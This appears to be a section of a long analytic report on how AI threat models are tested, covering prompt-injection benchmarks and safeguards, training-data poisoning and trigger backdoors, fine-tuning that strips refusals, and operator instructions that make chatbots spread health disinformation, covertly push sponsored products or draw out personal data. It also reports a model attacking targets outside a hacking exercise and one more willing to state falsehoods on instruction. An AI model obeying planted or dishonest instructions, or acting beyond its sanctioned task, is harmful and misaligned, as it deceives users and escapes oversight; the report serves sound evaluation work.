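The channel within a product can matter as much as the surface. The benchmark-score website Wizwand lists results for LivePI, a prompt injection benchmark. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, 2% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% against GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, every attack succeeded against both models and the other three tested. Fifteen successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%, so the small sample can't explain the difference. Differences between the attacks might explain it, since the list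 of scores doesn't establish that both channels carried the same instructions. Still, an operator who plans to connect the email assistant to the firm's group chat shouldn't rely on the email result.

### What safeguards change

The last column of the table shows the results with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for the browser. Auto mode combines the probes, which check incoming content, with a second model that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. For Opus 4.8, it reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

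None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the calculation used earlier for clean results would put the true success rate below about 0.23%. But they came from 129 environments with ten attempts each, and successes cluster by scenario. Counting environments instead is safer and raises the upper bound to about 2.3%.

This is a strong result that makes the raw browser rates less alarming for people who use Anthropic's own products. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses at least the probes, so none of its users face the 31.5% rate. A business that builds its own product on the model, such as the operator of the email assistant, would have to add equivalent protection. Until it does, the raw rate is the relevant one.

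Safeguards have also done much less on other surfaces. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, probes alone cut successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The browser results also don't show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted, which was the problem with the filter that Sakib and colleagues tested.

### Are the rates falling, and are the attackers realistic?

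Prompt injection has become much harder against some models. The clearest evidence comes from the July results, in which successive models were given the same tests. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate fell about 13-fold in coding and in computer use, and more than eightfold in the browser without safeguards. An operator who rejected a browsing agent because of Opus 4.8's rate without safeguards would have good reason to reconsider.

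Progress is uneven, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better on the Gray Swan benchmark than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, against 20.8% for GPT-5.5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticized Anthropic for disclosing this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The raw browser rate of 29.7% fits the finding about the model itself, but auto mode stopped every attack in the later test.

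Very low scores can also mean that the attacks are out of date. PromptArmor, a security company, claims that its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only one known to contain a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its tasks are longer than most, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that leading models are vulnerable, but if it is right, an operator who consulted any other benchmark would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can hijack.

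These tests may also exaggerate the danger. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that limiting the length or format of the injected text would better represent realistic attackers. A stranger may control only a product review or the subject line of an email, which leaves little room for false instructions. Anthropic calls its own threat model "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can optimise against the exact test scenarios and try many times. It says that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that each failed attempt makes detection more likely. Its browser test also includes only environments in which the agent is certain to see the attack, whereas many instructions planted on the open web will sit on pages that no agent opens.

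All of this is reasonable for a browsing agent, and it means the success rate per planted page is lower than the published figures. The gap is smaller for the email assistant, because its job is to read what arrives and the sender can be fairly sure it will see the message. If the assistant is sold to the public, a fraudster can also buy a subscription and practise on their own inbox, making as many attempts as the service allows without a victim noticing the failures.

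## Experiments on attackers who alter the model before it is used

The fraudster who emails the firm attacks an assistant that its developer has already tested. Other people can influence the model earlier, by writing text that ends up in its training data or by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on their own examples. The operator also writes its standing instructions. Testing the model as released means assuming that none of these people has done anything harmful, and both the attack grid and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark exclude attacks on training.

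### Suppliers of training data

In data poisoning, an attacker puts text into a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made larger models look safer, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest were trained on more than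 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

The researchers then had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger phrase, and measured how unpredictable the output was. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word pieces), or 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the data would have needed 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

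A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is relatively mild. Anthropic explains that the team chose it because its success is easy to measure, even straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is hard to measure reliably until the model has had further training. The choice limits what the result shows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic adds that earlier work found more harmful backdoors harder to plant.

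Even gibberish could disrupt the email assistant, though. Anyone who knew the phrase could put it in a message and ruin the office manager's summary. None of the six audited benchmarks tests for this kind of disruption.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps as a contractor who writes some of it.

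The study's biggest gap is that it didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. In one of the smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether a different attack survives later training. The attacker plants opinions in public online discussions so that a model trained on them comes to prefer one named entity over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, 7.4 points remained, or about 40% of the effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

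That is encouraging, but 1.3 billion parameters is still tiny. Later training may also overwrite a preference that shows up in ordinary answers more easily than a backdoor it never triggers. In the smallest model, a hundredth of the poison still left about a quarter of the effect after instruction tuning.

The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents may not hold in general either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of learning in which how poisoning scales depends on the regime.

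An attacker can poison pretraining data just by publishing text that a developer will collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Anthropic thinks that knowing how many documents to write doesn't help attackers much, because the hard part is getting those documents into the training data.

The developer has the best chance of detecting the attack, because it can search the data before training and look for backdoors afterwards. An operator who rents the model never sees the data. A filter might well catch 250 documents that all break into gibberish after the same phrase, but it would have more trouble with documents written as ordinary prose.

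A standard test before release will almost certainly miss a backdoor unless the tester knows the trigger, even if the test includes thousands of prompts. In the German and fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when they saw a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a near miss usually gives no warning. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows eight quadrillion three-token phrases.

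### People who fine-tune for ordinary reasons

An operator might fine-tune the email assistant on the firm's old correspondence so that its drafts match the house style. Nobody means any harm, but the fine-tuned model is no longer the one the developer tested.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular collections of everyday questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They ran the training five times for each combination of model and collection, changing only the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of training). Then they sent each version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

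The share rose substantially in every case, but it also varied with the random seed. In the most extreme example, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another after the same training. A buyer comparing two products could easily mistake this gap of about 40 requests out of 440 for a real difference in safety.

The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral publish without instruction tuning. If the experiment used those, some of the rise may have come from the models learning to answer requests at all, including harmful ones, rather than from losing safety training. This would also fit the finding that the Llama model was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers than after fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same questions, since a model can't learn much about following instructions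 from its own poor attempts. Fraser and colleagues instead conclude that new content causes the damage.

Earlier work by Qi and others, described by Fraser and colleagues, also found this effect. In their experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful, although both models had been through safety training.

The score also overstates the harm in some cases, because a model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one fine-tuned model offered a bland remark about the economy, and the grader counted it as a failure.

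GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, instead became safer when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own interface, for $17 to $38 a run. According to the log, OpenAI had run a safety evaluation on the fine-tuned model. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because the benchmark included requests for political persuasion. A company that keeps control of the weights can evidently check what its customers make and step in.

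A score measured before release applies only to the weights the developer released, so an operator who fine-tunes the model should run the test again, preferably on several training runs. The developer can get some warning by fine-tuning the model on a few ordinary datasets and retesting it before release, but it can't anticipate every customer's data. Retesting therefore falls mostly to the operator, who meant no harm and may not know there is a problem to check for.

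### Open-weight models and malicious fine-tuning

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and this is cheap. Fraser and colleagues cite a study by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which the original models refused every unsafe instruction and the fine-tuned ones refused about 1%.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, because the attacker works on a private copy and the developer has no account to flag or log to read. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once such a model is released, the company can't add safeguards or revoke access. Any test that might change the decision to release therefore has to be run beforehand.

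*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that OpenAI ran on the larger of its two gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues say a key flaw of the usual tests of whether a model refuses unsafe prompts is that they study only the released version. Their own, unusually specific threat model assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

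Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking exercises.

In one biology test, the released model scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Both scores are correct, but the first doesn't show what the model can do once a determined attacker has fine-tuned it.

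The full set of results was less alarming. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach the High level even after this training, and the company released the original version.

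This test is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, but "worst case" in the title is too strong. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their estimate may be too low, including small training sets, simple tools and no attempt to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Methods also improve after a test ends, and anyone can still download the 2025 weights and train them with later techniques.

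OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than existing open models, and found little difference. The comparison was cautious because it set a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss against models that had not been fine-tuned this way. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming significant.

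METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR counted eight. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to that level.

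METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text before publication. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the threat model allowed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Even if the firm meant well, an attacker would get most of the expensive work for free.

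### Operators who write harmful instructions

An operator can turn an assistant against its user without changing the model's weights. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. OpenAI's model card describes this order for gpt-oss. The ranking helps protect the user from instructions in strangers' emails, but a dishonest operator can use it against the user.

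In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions falsely and in a convincing scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, such as the claim that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four models, including GPT-4o, complied every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in eight of 20 answers. Users can't see such instructions (Cyprus Mail, *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, 2025).

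Tests with a malicious user can give very different results. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, the user asks for the health disinformation. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt, but four other platforms did not. The two studies used different products, and probably different model versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who gives the instructions. Still, ChatGPT's perfect result would be poor evidence about what an operator could make an OpenAI model do.

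Two experiments with human participants measured the effect on victims. In one, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, nine of which had hidden instructions to draw out personal details. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that the malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information than the harmless ones. That comparison overstates the attack's effect, because the harmless chatbots rarely asked for anything. A better comparison is with a form that invited people to share details in return for a more personal chat. Only 24% of people gave any details on the form, while more than 90% did so with the malicious chatbots.

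The most worrying chatbots were those that offered sympathy and shared stories, because people trusted them about as much as the harmless ones. Chatbots that asked bluntly, or offered something useful first, got somewhat more information, but people noticed and often lied to them.

In the second experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

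| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of a person's guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Listing sponsored books first in a chat had little effect, so the persuasion mattered more. Hiding the aim made the persuasion a third less successful than the sales pitch but halved the chance of discovery, which a dishonest operator might consider worthwhile. Labels didn't help much. The stakes were low, and since the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were presumably no worse than the others.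 The experiment shows that operators can steer people, but it didn't test how far people would follow when the choice could really hurt them.

Refusal training is as awkward a defence here as it is against planted instructions, because honest bookshops promote their books too.

Users have some defence if they suspect a problem. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful, where protection matters most. Even a faithful recommendation can mislead. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines shopping assistants in simulation and describes how a platform can ask only about the feature on which its favoured product excels. The part of the system that makes the recommendation receives no information about who the sponsor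 is, so an auditor who checked only that part would find nothing wrong.

This attack needs less access than any other in this section, since an account and a paragraph of text are enough. The company that hosts the model could detect the abuse because it receives both the instructions and the replies. But no such company is involved if the operator runs an open-weight model privately, as Zhan and colleagues did for their experiment.

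A developer can test before release how readily a model obeys harmful operators, and the experiment by Modi and colleagues would be cheap to repeat. But the developer can't test what a particular operator will write. *CogManip* (2026) found that goals such as making the user more dependent changed how DeepSeek-V3.2 manipulates people, and it recommends auditing the operator's instructions. One audit wouldn't be enough, because instructions can change suddenly, as happened when someone altered those of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation.

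## What companies tested before they decided to deploy

A developer decides whether to release a model before any operator writes instructions for it. Anthropic and OpenAI report the tests and safeguards behind that decision in a system card, which covers far more than a typical benchmark. The table sorts the tests in two cards from the first week of September 2026 by who causes the harm. The cards are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a single model released in two forms. Fable is for the public and blocks risky biology and hacking requests, while Mythos has looser blocks and goes to vetted customers.

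| Source of harm | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Harmful requests in single messages and conversations, misuse of agents, influence campaigns, weapons, hacking | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks, harmful requests in chat and to agents, weapons, hacking |
| Third party | Planted instructions on Gray Swan's benchmark, in coding, in computer use and in the browser | Planted instructions in OpenAI's own test and in Gray Swan's |
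| Distressed user | Suicide and self-harm, eating disorders | Self-harm, simulated users with mental health problems, under-18s |
| Person who alters the model | Some tests on a version without safeguards | Encryption and access controls, described in words |
| The model itself | Behavioural audit, honesty, sabotage and evasion of monitoring | Obeying restrictions, deception, evasion of monitoring |

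The tests of malicious users avoid several weaknesses of public benchmarks. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. OpenAI took half the fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate training data. But it also told the attacking models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, the earlier models were bound to look worse than GPT-6 Astra on these prompts.

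Some of the fixes for distressed users apply only in the developer's own app. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. The email assistant runs on its operator's instructions, so the office manager who asks for goodbye letters wouldn't benefit from that change.

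The table doesn't include dishonest operators, but Anthropic tested a similar case. It found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to knowingly make false statements when its standing instructions told it to, if it judged the harm to be low. A chatbot told to push sponsored books would be in roughly that position.

Fable 5 also has a safeguard against other AI developers, a threat that benchmarks rarely cover. Its classifiers, programs that flag certain topics, screen for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers and for work on building frontier models. Anthropic worries that rivals could build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards.

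People who alter the model get the least attention. No section of Anthropic's September card is devoted to poisoned training data or malicious fine-tuning. Leaving out fine-tuning is easier to defend for Claude than it would have been for gpt-oss, because nobody can download Claude's weights. That defense doesn't apply to data poisoning, which requires no access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some of this ground. Its argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests on eight claims. One is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, which presumably covers people who secretly train a model to misbehave. The defence of this claim takes up a page at most, compared with about nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another claim is that the company's threat modelling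 is sufficient. This is close to the first assumption that Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish and defend, and few other developers have tried to defend it.

The model itself gets the most attention. The September card has a 49-page alignment assessment, compared with nine pages on prompt injection and four on mental health. Page counts don't measure quality, but they roughly show where the effort went.

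Two tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, told only to complete a hacking exercise, attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks. Both results can be right, since ordinary coding and hacking exercises are very different settings. An operator can give more weight to OpenAI's result when choosing an agent for office work, but not when choosing one for security work.

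The November cards keep roughly the same divisions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 adds sections on escapes from test environments and on publishing harmful software packages, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The "Threat Modeling" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a part on biological and chemical threats.

### Numbers for some surfaces and words for others

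The four big American developers have differed most in what they publish about third-party attacks. VentureBeat compared their documents in spring 2026, when their current models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's open Llama models.

| Developer | Surfaces with a published result for prompt injection | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Attack success rate, with an adaptive attacker on several surfaces |
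| OpenAI | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | Robustness score against known attacks |
| Google | None | A statement that resistance had increased |
| Meta | The simulated offices of AgentDojo | Attack success rate with and without Meta's separate filters |

Google's separate safety report includes red teaming, but only for the dangerous capabilities it tracks, which don't include prompt injection. Meta's filters cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%, but an operator who installs a Llama model without them doesn't get that protection.

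The published numbers are also easy to misread because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI used known attacks on one surface and reported a score of 0.963, meaning that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic paid professionals to attack a different surface, its browser agent, and reported a success rate of 31.5% without safeguards. Comparing the two figures directly would make OpenAI's model look more than eight times as resistant. Because the company that tested hardest published the worst figure, other companies have a reason to run easier tests or publish nothing.

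VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to treat a surface without a published rate as untested, though a developer may have run tests it didn't publish. The comparison is also dated. By September, OpenAI had retired the connectors test because recent models did too well on it. OpenAI now reports an average rate of resistance to planted instructions, which was 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, and results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

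### How skilled and well funded the attacker is

For weapons, the cards define danger partly by who the model could help. Anthropic uses two levels for chemistry and biology. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

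At the first of these levels, the attacker lacks knowledge, which a model can supply. At the second, the attacker may already have money, a laboratory and trained staff, and lacks only exceptional talent. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model below the higher threshold can therefore still help the most dangerous attackers.

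OpenAI's highest level for hacking depends less on the attacker. GPT-6 Astra reached it because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the model does most of the work, who gets access and what the safeguards block matter more than the attacker's skill.

The safeguards also rest on assumptions about attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for dangerous models consist of classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests and security measures that protect the model's weights from theft. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that the security measures should stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups, but it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. This exclusion applied to the theft of weights, not to the classifiers.

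The two parts depend on each other because the classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so a state that stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers. The attackers whom the 2025 policy excluded are therefore among the well-resourced ones that Anthropic thinks an unprotected Mythos 5 could help. Anthropic at least declared the exclusion, and few companies could promise to keep out a determined intelligence agency. But a reader who sees only how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks would miss the exclusion.

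### Measuring what a novice gains

Testing a model alone can't fully show how much it helps a novice. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. Ideally, researchers assign people to the two groups at random and let both use ordinary resources such as web search, so that the difference in results shows what the model adds.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that companies should make such studies routine. They object that static benchmarks leave people out, and that most evaluations involving people use them as judges. For example, Google once asked experts to assess an early Gemini model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about weapons. This measures whether the answers are accurate, but not whether a novice could act on them. Red teaming has a similar gap, because testers usually stop once the model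 has produced something harmful.

A static test can overestimate or underestimate risk. A novice might be unable to use a correct answer because the hard part is laboratory technique, while a model that fails a task on its own might succeed with a person who notices its mistakes and asks again. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people contributed anything or just copied the model's answers.

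They measure uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

They would treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when nobody can do the task without the model, as a sign that the model has crossed an important boundary. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, since missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

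The ratio has problems as a basis for a release decision. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful task. If a model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, $U$ is 5 and there are four more successes. If it raises the rate from 20% to 60%, $U$ is 3 but there are 400 more successes. Expected harm depends on the difference between the rates, so a study should report that as well as the ratio. A small sample can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If none of 20 people succeeds without the model, their true success rate could be as high as 14%, so a single success among 20 people with the model would be very weak evidence that the model helped.

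Vaccaro and colleagues think the uplift studies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have too few participants, lack control groups or use inconsistent methods. Anthropic's latest exercise seems open to part of this criticism. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the Fable 5.2 card, teams had 16 hours to work on one of two problems with Mythos 5.2. One involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results achieved with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without Mythos 5.2.

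Sixteen hours is about two working days, so this suggests a speed-up of around seven times. But graders and participants estimated the baseline, and they may be poor judges of how they would have managed without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. The exercise is also a stand-in for dangerous work, and because it included expert teams, it is more relevant to CB-2 than to what a novice could do. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its decision. METR had the same complaint about OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss.

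Time is the main obstacle to better studies. A large study with human participants can take months, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before OpenAI released it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a quicker test can still find weaknesses. With the outer layer of biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The full product had refused these requests all along, so testing only the full product would have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

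To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using earlier human studies to estimate how the two are related. This fits poorly with their argument that benchmarks miss what people and models achieve together. The method might work for small updates, but it would need many more good studies than anyone has run.

Until then, a company can act as if the answer were yes. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that this activated the matching safeguards. Such caution will block more of biologists' legitimate requests, but it doesn't require a precise estimate of uplift.

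### The decision to make auto mode the default

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It can ask the user to approve each risky action, such as running a command, but people who see dozens of these requests tend to approve them without reading them. In auto mode, which also appeared in the browser tests, a classifier decides instead. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

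*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by software developer Simon Willison, describes two pieces of evidence that Anthropic published for the change. In the first study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and at one point the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

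For the second, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and apparently ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This test was better than most because an outside company ran it and Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on the scenarios. The calculation used earlier for clean results puts the true success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or below about 4% if each scenario counts only once.

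Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Six days before the change, he wrote that he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop certain attacks through malicious software packages.

In late August, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack outside the test set that took control of Claude Code in auto mode in three or four out of five runs, depending on the variant. Five runs is a small sample, but if the runs were independent, even three successes would imply a true rate of at least about 19%. That is far above the earlier result of 4% but doesn't contradict it, because the attack was of a different kind. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The attacker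 was still a third party who controlled content that the agent read, so the test had included the right class of attacker but not everything that such an attacker can do.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. By his paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Rehberger argues that the real protection is isolation, meaning the agent runs in a closed-off environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach, so it can do little damage if hijacked. Willison gives the same advice.

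The reply is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had promoted the feature. In July, a member of the Claude Code team said that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another said that the announcement should have claimed to defeat the whole problem. A user who heard those remarks would reasonably have taken auto mode for a security measure. A developer can legitimately call a safeguard only a convenience, but it should do so before making it the default.

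Deploying auto mode still looks better than leaving people to approve commands out of habit. In the study with paid testers, people let 86.4% of the dangerous commands through, and auto mode would have let through 11%. Programmers working on their own computers may be more careful than paid testers, but they would have to be far more careful to reverse the result. Approval requests probably would not have stopped Rehberger's attack either, since each step looked harmless.

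People who no longer have to approve actions will probably let the agent work for longer and on more things. If that exposed it to eight times as many dangerous commands, the gain would disappear. Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval but not with isolation, the most secure option. Isolation takes some effort to set up and stops the agent from doing some useful work, which may be why it isn't the default. Programmers can use both auto mode and isolation, and should if their agent reads strangers' code.

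### What the law requires companies to state

Anthropic says it has to meet two sets of rules on serious risks from its models: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Both require developers to write down parts of a threat model, though neither requires one for every kind of harm.

The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk they identify, they must develop scenarios of how it could cause harm. If a scenario involves malicious people, testers must draw out as much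 of the model's capability as those people realistically could.

The code also requires signatories to state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A signatory therefore has to write down a limit like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Signatories send the details to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. An operator choosing a model may therefore never see the details.

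California's act, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. It must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

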